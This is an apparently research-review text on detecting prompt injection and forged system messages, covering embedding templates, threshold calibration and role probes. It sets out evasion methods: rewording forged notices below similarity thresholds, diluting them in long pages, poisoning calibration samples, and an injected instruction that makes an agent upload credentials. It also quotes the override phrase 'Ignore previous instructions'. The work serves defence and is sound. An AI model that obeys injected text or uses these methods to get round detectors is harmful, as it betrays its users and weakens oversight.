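Cosine similarities also aren't comparable between models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) examined sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly unrelated. Most of the models gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, while the widely used E5 family gave them 0.6 to 1. A cosine of 0.8 may therefore indicate a close paraphrase in one model but not in another.

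### Negation and shared topic

Embeddings tend to place a statement close to its negation. Cao compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Of the nine models compared, eight placed the negation closer than the paraphrase and one scored the two equally.

The headline is an unusually bad case, though. Across the whole dataset, when people rated two sentences as almost equivalent, the models placed the true paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs that people rated as roughly equivalent, they did so about half the time. Cao concludes that the models give more weight to topic and sentence structure than to negation.

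Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in a working agent system. The system used cosine similarity to check that a rewritten instruction still meant the same as the original, and raised an alarm if the score fell below 0.60. Frias tried 56 edits that changed the meaning, such as weakening "must" to "should" or altering a quantity. The check caught none of them, and the lowest score was 0.83. An instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest pain scored 0.96 against an instruction to administer it.

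Frias then tested meaning and wording separately, using versions of each sentence that kept or reversed its meaning, each in both similar and different words. All nine model set-ups distinguished similar from different words almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975. When the amount of shared wording was equal, their AUROC for distinguishing the same meaning from the opposite ranged from 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.815.

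The two best set-ups reached 0.79 to 0.90 in the hardest comparison, between reversals and paraphrases that both kept most of the original words. Some embeddings therefore carry information about negation, but a single threshold uses it poorly, because the best threshold for similar wording was far from the best one for different wording. The test had only ten sentence pairs in each category, so the exact figures are uncertain.

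These errors have different consequences in a detector of imitations, which raises an alarm when similarity is *high*. If a legitimate app outputs "your session has not ended yet", the message's similarity to "your session has ended" causes a false alarm. Some of these alarms are useful, because if only the system may report on the microphone, an app shouldn't output a message that it is on or that it is off.

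Thorough rewording is the greater danger. Frias's rewrites that kept the meaning shared only about 6% of their words with the original and moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversals did. A completely reworded false goodbye may therefore score lower for similarity than a harmless sentence that repeats most of the template.

A shared topic can cause false matches even without negation. In a meditation app, "your session is complete" refers to the meditation, but the sentence is close in topic and wording to a notice that the app has closed.

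*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes further training an embedding model to separate a statement from negated and hedged versions of it, using sets of three sentences written by a language model. Cao does not retrain the model, but gives more weight to the numbers in the embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations. This improved the handling of negation without affecting other uses, since software can return to the original weighting for those.

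Frias's own fixes were less successful. A rule that used both the cosine and the share of words in common reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on altered and faithful texts, which is 0.5 for guessing) of 0.750 on one set of texts, but only 0.533 on another set written separately. The relation between wording and meaning had changed with the author, which is a problem for a detector that has to work on text from many strangers.

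### Short notices in long documents

An embedding represents a text as a whole, so a one-line notice can disappear in a long page. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, explain why with a simplified model in which a document's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings. Let the document have *k* sentences, and let *C* be the average of 1 minus the cosine over all pairs of them, which measures how varied they are. The average cosine between a sentence and the whole document is then:

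√(1 − *C*(*k* − 1)/*k*)

The more varied a document's sentences are, the less its embedding resembles any of them. A system notice in an unrelated article resembles that embedding less than the average sentence does.

Suppose the sentences of an article have a cosine of 0.6 with one another and 0.2 with a template. The attacker adds one sentence, an exact copy of the template, which would score 1 on its own. Under the averaging model, the whole document scores as follows.

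| Length of the article | Score without the copy | Score with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 sentences | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 99 sentences | 0.26 | 0.27 |

In the short article, the copy raises the score noticeably, but the score stays far below 0.8. In the long article, the copy raises it by about 0.01, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between articles.

Real models behave much as if they averaged sentences. Gao and colleagues joined groups of ten sentences from scientific papers and embedded each group as a single text. The more the sentences in a group differed from one another, the further they tended to be from the group's embedding, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

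*Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) tested eight models and found that irrelevant text at the start of a document reduced its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than the same text at the end. An injected notice in the last paragraph of a page therefore affects the similarity score less than one in the first.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) hides instructions in papers, résumés, code changes and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The instructions claim to come from an authority, such as a conference's organising committee. A detector based on embeddings missed every attack in all four kinds of synthetic document and gave no false alarms, so it seems to have treated every document as harmless. Because it is a general injection detector, the result doesn't measure template matching directly, but averaging would affect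 both methods.

Trained classifiers can have the same problem. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that one classifier gave an innocently worded instruction a score of 0.523 on its own and 0.070 inside a document. Placing the instruction in the document made it an indirect attack, so its score should have risen.

The usual remedy is windowing, or scoring short passages separately. The windows should be about as long as the templates and should overlap, or a notice may be split between two windows. If each window starts halfway through the previous one, any notice up to half a window long will lie entirely inside some window. A file of 3,000 tokens then needs 119 windows of 50 tokens. Computing so many embeddings takes time, and more windows also mean more false alarms. If each window has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a harmless document with 50 windows has a 64% chance of at least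 one.

A detector can also compare windows within a single document, which requires no templates. Munirathinam's writing-style detector treats an injected passage as the work of a second author. It computes nine features for each window of 50 tokens, including average sentence length, the share of capital letters and the share of command verbs. It then measures how much these features change from one window to the next and raises an alarm if the largest change exceeds a threshold.

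Munirathinam generated 80 documents, 30 of them with an injected passage. On these, the pattern-based detectors alone had an F1 score of 0.889. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Adding the style detector raised the score to 1.000. On 50 held-out documents, the style detector alone scored 0.000 because it missed all 30 attacks. It also flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. The scores of 1.000 and 0.000 aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes the pattern-based detectors.

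The injected passages in the first set included orders in capital letters in the middle of calm business prose, while those in the held-out set matched the tone of the surrounding text. Both false alarms came from wiki pages that switched from a list to ordinary paragraphs.

A forged reminder with tags might stand out more than those polite requests did, at least in an email. In a log file or a page of code, much of the surrounding text would look similar. The style detector also skips anything under 100 tokens, which excludes most replies from voice apps.

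### Drift from a clean copy

Another use of embeddings is to measure how far a text has moved from a harmless version of itself. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, call this distance drift. For a clean text *x* and a suspect text *x*′, it is:

drift(*x*, *x*′) = 1 − cos(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′))

This approach flags an injection when similarity is low. Sekar and colleagues fine-tuned four embedding models on pairs of texts, some with two clean versions and some with a clean and an injected version. They then tested the models on 51,603 other pairs, about half of which contained an injection, from a dataset of attack emails. Three of the models detected 94% to 95% of the attacks, and the smallest detected 82%.

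The reported false-alarm rates ranged from 1.7% to 5.5%. They don't quite match the accuracy figures in the same table, so it is safer to treat them as roughly a few per cent.

The way the threshold was set probably makes the method look better than it is. The software fitted two bell curves to the drift scores, one for clean pairs and one for injected pairs, and searched for a threshold that would flag about half of all pairs with no more than 3% false alarms. Half of the test pairs were attacks, but an operator whose incoming email contains one attack in ten thousand messages could not use that target.

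The more basic difficulty is that the method needs a copy of the input without the injected text. A researcher who creates an attack has such a copy, but the recipient of a stranger's email does not. An earlier version of a file or web page could serve instead, but then every legitimate edit also causes drift.

Dilution also affects this method. In the averaging example above, adding the notice to the nine-sentence article causes a drift of only 0.008, and adding it to the 99-sentence article causes a drift of less than 0.0001. Further training may enlarge these small differences.

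### Reserved messages and stores of known attacks

The same similarity measure makes a different detector when its list holds known attacks instead of reserved messages, as it does in many filters for language models. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). Someone collects attack prompts from public repositories, research datasets and security tests, computes their embeddings and saves them in a database. The filter flags new text close enough to any entry, and the operator adds new attacks as they appear.

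Jaiswal and colleagues tested this and four other defences on small open models, with 74 elaborate prompts for each model. With the attack store in place, roughly 25% to 30% of the prompts still succeeded against the larger models. A keyword filter did worse, with about 42% succeeding against one model. Asking another language model to judge each answer did better, with no successful attacks on two of the models. These rates depend on the models' own resistance as well as on the filter, so they aren't the share of attacks the filter missed.

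A template list of reserved system messages and a store of known attacks catch different injections. "Goodbye" from an app that stays open resembles a reserved message but no known injection, since it gives no order, while "Ignore previous instructions" resembles many known attacks but no notice that a system would send. The attack store tends to wrongly flag security articles that quote attacks, and the template list tends to wrongly flag genuine announcements that an app is closing.

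An operator can also compile a complete list of its own reserved messages, because it wrote them. It needs to update the list when it changes a message, and should keep the old wording for as long as users would still believe it. A list of known attacks is never complete, and how well it works depends on how often attackers repeat themselves. On three public benchmarks, Munirathinam's pattern-based detectors caught about 92% of attacks that openly overrode instructions, but only about 37% of those that read like ordinary requests.

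A list of protected text can be as short as one entry. To stop their chatbot from revealing its system prompt, Ahmed and colleagues compare each answer with the prompt and block any with a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more. This check detects leaks, but it has the same advantage as a template list, because the operator knows in advance exactly what text to protect.

An operator can check the same text against both a list of reserved notices and a list of stored attacks, but the two lists may need different thresholds. Reserved notices are often a few words long, while stored attacks can run to several paragraphs, so similarity scores for the two lists may not fall in the same range.

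## Setting the threshold from legitimate responses

Similarity scores vary so much between embedding models that each operator has to decide how high is too high by scoring real text. Zhang and colleagues did this for the Skill Response Checker, their voice-assistant detector, and published the numbers. They scored legitimate replies and reworded system messages, and set the threshold at 0.8, between the two groups. The procedure is easy to copy, but the 0.8 figure is based on fewer independent cases than it seems to be.

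### How the Skill Response Checker works

In the 2018 version of the study, Zhang and colleagues call the checker's template list a blacklist. The list includes silence, so an empty reply also counts as a match.

For the comparison, they trained an embedding model on the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model is a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word from both ends while keeping a running summary. Most SNLI sentences describe everyday scenes in photographs, so the model learned from text quite unlike a goodbye or an update notice.

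The score of a reply *x* against templates *t*₁ to *t*ₙ is the highest absolute cosine similarity:

*s*(*x*) = max over *i* of |cos(*f*(*x*), *f*(*t*ᵢ))|

The absolute value turns a cosine of −0.9 into 0.9. Sentence embeddings rarely point in nearly opposite directions, so this probably makes little difference.

If the score is above 0.8, the checker marks the reply as suspicious, but it warns the user only if she then gives a command. The warning could remind her which app she is talking to. Honest goodbyes trigger no warning because an app that really closes receives no further commands. If the app has stayed open, the next command shows that the session is still running.

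### The argument for 0.8

The legitimate replies came from sleep-sound apps that Zhang and colleagues had published and from conversations they held with 20 popular apps. The highest score among these replies was 0.79. Zhang and colleagues then used a neural paraphrasing model to reword the templates and scored each new version against its original. The lowest of those scores was 0.83.

The choice of 0.8 depends on three premises:

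1. Future legitimate replies will score like the collected ones, so very few will exceed 0.8.
2. An attacker's rewordings will score like the machine's, so nearly all will exceed 0.8.
3. The gap between 0.79 and 0.83 reflects a real difference between the two kinds of text, and more data would not close it.

Zhang and colleagues believe the method can find the right threshold, but they say 0.8 may not be the best value and that the companies running the assistants have the data to improve on it. They also acknowledge that their data may not cover all real attacks and that attackers could find ways around the detector once its design is public.

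### Where the legitimate replies came from

Zhang and colleagues don't say how many replies they scored. Their own apps received thousands of requests, but one team wrote all the replies, for apps that did much the same thing and offered nine sounds. Scoring a reply such as "playing rain sounds" a thousand times gives no more information about other apps' replies than scoring it once.

The number of apps in the sample is a better guide than the number of replies to how the threshold will treat a new app. The researchers published five of the apps themselves, so the sample contains at most 25 apps, or 21 if those five, which are nearly identical, count as one.

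The same problem arises in robotics. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that scores a robot's behaviour at every step. Because the steps within a run are correlated, the paper sets the threshold using whole runs, and a run counts as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any point. For voice apps, the equivalent would be to record only the highest score from each app's conversations. *IDEA* (2026), which detects hidden backdoors in agents that operate apps on a screen, also treats the app as the unit. It assigns all data from one app to building the score, setting the threshold or testing, so the test always uses unfamiliar apps.

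The 0.79 figure suggests that the sample was narrow. A reply that repeats a template word for word scores 1, so no legitimate reply in the sample did so. Honest apps do say goodbye, so either the template list had no common farewell or none of the collected conversations ended with one. Alexa already had 23,758 apps in November 2017. If "Goodbye" is on the list, some honest app in a store that size will surely match it, which raises the highest legitimate score to 1. No threshold can then separate the two groups, and the checker has to rely on whether a command follows.

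### Rewordings by a machine and by an attacker

The paraphrasing model had no reason to avoid the detector, so its output shows what ordinary rewordings score. An attacker can write many versions and keep the lowest-scoring one that still sounds official. If only 2% of ordinary rewordings scored below 0.8, the detector would catch 98% of randomly chosen ones, but an attacker who wrote 100 independent versions would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

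The lowest score also depends on how much the paraphrasing model changes the text. A model that swaps a word or two will produce high scores, whereas Frias's complete rewrites moved the embedding much further than small edits did. The 0.83 therefore partly reflects the paraphrasing model. It also provides no information about invented notices, such as SRLabs' false security update.

It makes sense to set the threshold from legitimate replies and measure detection separately. Honest developers have no motive to imitate the assistant, so their past replies are a reasonable guide to future ones, at least for a while. Attackers change their wording in response to the detector, so past attacks can't guarantee what the next one will look like.

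### What the highest of *n* scores guarantees

Suppose the first premise holds perfectly, and the next legitimate reply is just like the *n* collected ones. The replies are then exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Each of the *n* + 1 replies is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/(*n* + 1), ignoring ties. With 500 collected replies, this is about 0.2%. An assistant that handles a million legitimate replies would mark about 2,000 of them as suspicious, even though none of the original 500 scored above the threshold.

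This is an average over all the samples that the researchers might have drawn, and an unlucky sample does worse. To find out how much worse, let *p* be the true share of legitimate replies that score above the threshold. The chance that none of *n* independent replies does so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

By the "rule of three", if no false alarm occurs in *n* cases, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact form of this bound for attacks. After a warning was added to one model's prompt, none of 384 attacks succeeded, which supports a true success rate below 0.8%.

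| Independent legitimate cases | Average share above their maximum | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.8% | 11% |
| 500 | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.10% |

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, then, an operator needs about 3,000 independent replies without a single alarm.

The rule of three normally requires a threshold fixed before seeing the data, but Zhang and colleagues set theirs just above the highest score they had seen. The bound still holds. If *L* is the score that a share *p* of all replies exceed, then the true share of replies above the sample maximum can be greater than *p* only if all *n* sampled replies scored below *L*. The chance of that is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

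If apps are the independent cases, the top row of the table applies. Assuming conversations of similar length, about 4% of new apps on average would give at least one reply that scores above the old maximum, though a rate of 11% is also consistent with the data. Some of these replies would not trigger a warning because no command follows them.

The gap between 0.79 and 0.83 is also less reassuring than it looks, because more data could narrow it but not widen it. More legitimate replies could raise the highest legitimate score, and more paraphrases could lower the lowest paraphrase score. If the researchers had collected twice as many independent legitimate replies, there would have been an even chance of finding the highest score in the new half. An increase of just over 0.01 in that score would have put a legitimate reply above the threshold.

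### The tests on 25 attacks and 9,582 requests

The full system has a second component, the User Intention Classifier, which analyzes what the user says to detect when she is trying to address the assistant or another app while the current app is still listening.

The classifier compares the user's words with known system commands, using both the highest and the average similarity, and checks whether the user named an app from the store. The words alone aren't enough, because someone using a sleep-sound app who says "play thunderstorm sounds" might want a sound from that app or a different app called "Thunderstorm Sounds". The classifier therefore also measures how closely the user's words match the current app's previous reply and the sentences of its store description.

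Two experts labelled 550 real conversations to train the classifier. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so the right answer was often unclear even to people. Few of the real requests were attempts to switch, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some of them with launch phrases from the app stores, which gave them 1,100 examples of each kind. The best classifier had a precision of 96.5% (the share of its alarms that were right) and found 95.2% of the attempts. The added launch phrases probably made the task easier, since they tend to contain app names, which the classifier checks for.

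To test the whole system, the researchers logged conversations with ten popular apps and edited them into 25 attacks. The system detected all 25, but only the ten false endings tested the Skill Response Checker. The other 15 were user commands meant for the assistant, which the classifier handles.

If the checker's true detection rate is *d*, it catches all ten attacks with probability *d*¹⁰. This equals 5% when *d* is 0.74, so the result supports a detection rate of at least 74%, with 95% confidence. Using all 25 attacks would give 89%, but that would count the classifier's detections as the checker's.

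Even 74% may be too high for reworded messages, because some of the ten endings were empty replies, which a program can recognize without comparing meanings. If half were empty (the study doesn't give the split), the other five would support only 55%. The false ending also replaced the last reply in each conversation, so no command came after it. "Detected" presumably means the checker marked the reply as suspicious, since the rule for warning a user requires a command. The checker would have to catch 59 independent imitations in a row to support a detection rate of 95%.

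The study also reports a precision of 95.6% on real conversations, for the classifier alone. Among 9,582 user requests, the classifier flagged 341 as attempts to address the assistant or another app, and the researchers confirmed 326 of these. They could not calculate how many it had missed, because nobody had labelled the rest. They report no false-alarm rate for the checker on replies other than those used to set its threshold.

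### Choosing a threshold by rank

If the threshold is set above every legitimate score, one unusual reply can determine it. An operator who can accept a few false alarms can choose a lower threshold. With 999 legitimate scores and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 990th as the threshold. A new legitimate reply brings the total to 1,000 and is equally likely to take any rank. It scores above the threshold only if it is among the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

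This is the conformal rule. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which detects inputs that someone has altered to fool a classifier, states it for any target *α*. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest of the *n* legitimate scores, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The rule makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. It needs exchangeable cases and a scoring method that the operator fixed before computing these scores. Taking the maximum, as Zhang and colleagues in effect did, is the special case with a target of 1/(*n* + 1).

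The rule is useless when the sample is too small. With 50 replies and a target of 1%, *k* is 51, but there is no 51st score, so the threshold is infinite. The detector then meets the 1% target for false alarms by never raising an alarm. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which applies conformal methods to attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules over several turns, also notes that a conformal guarantee can hold while the result is useless.

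The 1% is also an average over possible samples. With 999 scores, the threshold's true false-alarm rate will be between roughly 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of samples. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% should set the threshold at the 995th score instead of the 990th, but will then miss more attacks.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback in phishing and spam filters. They used 2,000 legitimate emails to set a conformal threshold with a 1% target, and compared it with a threshold tuned in the usual way on a separate set of emails.

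| Model giving the score | False alarms, usual threshold | False alarms, conformal | Attacks caught, usual threshold | Attacks caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

GPT-4o lost so much because it gave only ten different scores, and a threshold can't separate emails with the same score. The choice was therefore between a threshold with 1.5% false alarms, which is over the target, and one with 0.1%, which missed almost half the attacks. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary and averaged three runs, the number of different scores rose to 105 and detection rose to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms. They also broke ties at random, which raised detection to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on chance. Cosine similarity has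 much finer steps, so ties should matter less for a template list, except where many apps send the same stock reply.

Bista and colleagues also varied the number of legitimate emails used to set the BERT threshold. With 100 emails, a 1% target amounts to setting the threshold at the highest score among them. The false alarm rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some samples went well over the target. With 1,000 emails, the average stayed the same and the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples.

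A small sample makes detection unpredictable too. Yao and colleagues studied attacks that insert text to change the topics language models assign to news articles. Their detector raises an alarm when the model's confidence is low. With 100 clean articles and a false-alarm target of 5%, the conformal threshold is the 96th smallest score, so it depends on a few unusual articles. The researchers repeatedly drew 100 articles from a pool of 500 and reset the threshold each time. On one model, the share of successful attacks that the detector missed ranged from 24% to 64% across 95% of the draws, although the attacks and the model stayed the same.

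*SearchInject* (2026), which filters manipulated pages out of AI search results, chooses the threshold more directly. It uses the threshold that catches the most attacks while flagging at most 0.5% of clean results in the calibration data. On that data, it flagged 0.498% of clean results and caught 80.4% of manipulated pages, but the paper states that these results guarantee nothing about new samples. For a large sample, the conformal rule would choose almost the same threshold from the clean scores. However, its guarantee requires exchangeable cases, and this data counts a page once for each search that returns it.

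Choosing the threshold on the test data gives still weaker evidence. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a comparison of injection detectors, picks the threshold for 1% false alarms on the same harmless texts used for evaluation. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to set the threshold in advance.

These rules give no guarantee once legitimate text changes. In *Confidently Wrong*, two of the three detectors flagged 15% and 40% of harmless documents at a threshold set for 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts. Detection can also shift. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that detection in new applications depends partly on how one sets the threshold.

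An attacker may also try to influence the legitimate sample. Suppose someone publishes a harmless app that says "your session has ended" just before it closes, and the operator includes this reply in the sample. Under the maximum rule, one such reply with a score of 1 stops the detector from ever raising an alarm again. If the threshold is instead set from 999 scores with a target of 1%, the attacker needs ten such replies. Counting each app once makes this harder, because the attacker then has to get ten apps into the sample.

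### Adding templates to the list

An operator will want to add templates over time to cover new notices and wordings that attackers have tried. Because the score is the maximum over the list, a new template can raise a legitimate reply's score but never lower it. A threshold that was right for the old list may therefore be too low for the new one.

If each of *N* templates has an independent probability *p* of wrongly matching a legitimate reply, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* at 0.1%, this gives 1% for ten templates, 4.9% for 50 and 18% for 200. In practice the increase is usually smaller, because similar templates, such as ten ways of saying goodbye, mostly match the same replies.

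The same formula applies to documents split into windows, where its effect can be large. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector for injected instructions that wait for a later trigger. It scores overlapping 15-word windows and uses the highest score. The researchers set the threshold for 5% false alarms on company emails, which averaged 38 windows each. At that threshold, the false alarm rate was 5.8% on other emails from the same source and 83.9% on government reports, which averaged 1,335 windows. When they cut the reports to 100 words and set the threshold on emails of the same length, the rate was 5.5%, so most of the increase came from length rather than subject.

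One solution is to make each comparison stricter. To keep the overall false-positive rate at *α*, the rate for each of the *N* templates should be 1 − (1 − *α*)^(1/*N*), which is 0.02% for 50 templates and a 1% target. Measuring such a small rate requires a great many legitimate replies. It is easier to apply the conformal rule to the final score, the maximum over the whole list. The threshold then reflects the number of templates and their overlap, but the operator must rescore the legitimate replies and reset the threshold whenever the list or the embedding model changes.

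### Checking replies against an app's description

A later monitor for voice apps, described by Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, checks for replies that ask for personal information the app doesn't need, rather than measuring resemblance to system messages. Two of the researchers, XiaoFeng Wang and Yuan Tian, had also worked on the Skill Response Checker.

They first studied how Amazon checks apps after publication. Amazon tested their apps for about seven weeks, mostly from Monday to Wednesday. After this testing ended, one of their apps began asking for a phone number, but only between two and four in the afternoon. It stayed in the store for several months, until they removed it themselves. Replies recorded during a review may therefore not represent what the same app says later, so an operator setting a threshold should collect replies from normal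 use and keep collecting them.

Their own monitor examines every reply while the user is talking to the app. It uses keywords and grammar to find requests for personal information, such as "What's your zip code?". It accepts the request if the app has declared the matching permission, which the user must grant explicitly. If not, it searches the app's store description for related keywords. When it finds none, a language model judges whether the description implies a need for the information. A restaurant finder whose description mentions searching the user's area passes when it asks for a zip code, although the description never mentions zip codes. A pest-control app that offers household tips doesn't pass when it asks for a phone number.

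There is no similarity threshold to set because the model makes the decision, but the evidence for its accuracy has the same limits. Le and colleagues labelled 446 apps and kept 20% of them, about 89, for validation. Their 99.0% accuracy corresponds to about one error, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. They also stopped training early to avoid overfitting, which normally means checking results on those same apps, so the reported accuracy may be slightly too high.

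The two approaches catch different attacks. If a quiz app poses as a bank and asks for a phone number, the monitor can flag the request however the app words it, because a quiz doesn't need the number. But a false goodbye doesn't include a request for information, so the monitor lets it through.

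## Measuring whether the model itself takes the text for a trusted message

A template list, a store of known attacks and an app's store description all give a detector something outside the model to compare a text with. When the target is a language model, its operator can also inspect the numbers the model computes as it processes the text, and estimate whether the model represents the text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. A forged reminder that the model represents as a user's message would then score high however the attacker worded it, and nobody would need to maintain a list of templates.

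Measuring whether the model takes the text for a trusted message is also closer to the definition of an imitation, which depends on the text's effect on its reader. Similarity to a template is only indirect evidence of that effect. The method can't help with voice apps that deceive their listeners, because those apps target people.

### Linear probes

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, that reflect the token and the text before it. A linear probe is a classifier trained on these activations. For each possible label, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the products. It then picks the label with the highest total. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

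Ye and colleagues built probes that estimate the role of each token, choosing among system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning (the notes a model writes for itself before it answers). They turn the totals into probabilities with the standard formula for logistic regression with several labels. If *h* is a token's list of activations, and *w*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ are the weights and the constant for role *r*, then

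P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σ exp(*w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ)

where the sum runs over all five roles *k*. Suppose the totals for a token are 3 for user, 1 for tool and 0 for each of the other roles. The probe then gives about 78% user, 11% tool and 4% for each of the rest. The paper calls the user figure the token's "userness" and the system figure its "systemness".

A probe this simple can't compute much itself, so if it predicts well, the activations must already hold the information in an accessible form. The model may not use that information, so researchers also have to check whether the probe's output predicts what the model does.

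### Training the probes on tags alone

Labelled conversations would seem the obvious training data, but in real conversations the tags and the style go together. User messages have user tags, and they also sound like questions. A probe trained on them could learn to recognize questions and still appear to measure roles. Ye and colleagues therefore kept the text constant and varied only the tags:

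1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long.
2. They wrapped every passage in the tags of each of the five roles, which gave about 1,250 sequences per model.
3. They ran the model on these sequences and saved the activations of the passage at each layer, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. They trained one probe per layer to predict which tags had surrounded a token.

Because the same words appear under all five roles, the probe can't use them to identify the role. It could still use their position, because some models write their reasoning and answer in one block, with the answer always starting later. The researchers added random filler of varying length to remove this clue.

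The researchers accepted a probe only if it worked on new web text and also identified the roles in real conversations, which it had not been trained on. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the probe gave the assistant's answers an average assistant score of 96%. The score was still 92% when the researchers removed all the tags, and also when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. In the latter case, the average user score was only 1%.

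This result is surprising because the probe was trained only on tags. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as the assistant" and "sounds like the assistant" in the same way. In a footnote, they say more cautiously that the two overlap as far as a linear probe can detect.

### User-style text inside tool tags

For an AI agent, the important case is text that sounds like a user but arrives as tool output. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations from two public collections and measured the users' messages in their proper tags and again inside tool tags. They measured at a middle layer in each of four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

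| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Tool probability in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed at 76% to 88% in tool tags, only 3 to 12 points lower than in user tags. It would have dropped to nearly zero if the tags determined the role. Other layers gave similar results, so the tags didn't determine the role later in the computation either.

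### Userness and the success of attacks

This matters for security only if the model also acts on the role it assigns to the text. Ye and colleagues tested this with 1,000 attacks on an agent running gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to summarise a Wikipedia article that contained an instruction to find a file of credentials and upload it.

The researchers put the same instruction in 212 frames, changing only the text around it. Some frames stated explicitly who the text came from, others borrowed the message headers of other models, and 30 did not indicate a role. The probe measured userness on the instruction alone.

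The attack success rate rose almost steadily with userness, from 2% in the lowest band to 70% in the highest. Frames that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by userness. So a bare claim about the source changed how the model represented the words that followed, even though the probe was never trained on such claims.

Userness also predicted success in a regression that held the claimed role constant, with each extra ten percentage points of userness multiplying the odds of success by about 1.8. The paper reports a similar relationship for attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning.

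Because the instruction never changed, its wording can't explain the difference. But a frame may also affect how conspicuous the instruction is or how clearly it stands apart from the page, so the experiment is better evidence that userness predicts success than that it causes success. The experiment covers only one model, one instruction and one kind of task. About 30% of attacks failed even in the highest band, so a model can represent a text as the user's and still not follow it.

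### Systemness and position

On gpt-oss-20b, systemness depended mostly on the text's position, although it seems the natural measure for imitations of system messages. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. Untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% systemness, even though none of it came from the system. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it.

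System prompts normally come first, so the model may have learned to treat an early position as a sign that text is a system prompt. The researchers leave other models to future work because developers train models on system prompts in very different ways.

Position isn't the only factor, though. In 160 prompts where the system and the user gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of systemness to userness predicted which one the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens.

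A reserved message that arrives late in a conversation might therefore register only weakly as "system", whether it is real or forged. This would fit Bui's finding that OpenDev's reminders worked better in the user role, although Bui didn't measure activations. If an application sends its reminders in the user role, a successful forgery has to pass for user text, so a detector that checks only systemness could miss it.

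### From perceived role to an alarm

The software that lays out the conversation knows the true role of every token. A detector could compare this with the role the probe finds and raise an alarm when they differ. Ye and colleagues raise this possibility only as an open question and don't test it. For tool output of *n* tokens, one simple version of the score would be the average probability of a role with more authority:

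*m* = (1/*n*) Σ [P(user | *h*ᵢ) + P(system | *h*ᵢ)]

Their own figures suggest this might not work well. The messages that scored 76% to 88% userness inside tool tags were from users in ordinary conversations, not injections. In a separate set of 100 attacks through web pages, the injected instruction averaged 51%. The surrounding text differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a customer's email asking for a refund may well sound more like a user than an attack does. An alarm based on the mismatch alone could flag much of a support agent's inbox.

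Averaging over a whole page would hide a short notice, as it does with sentence embeddings, so a working detector would need windows here too.

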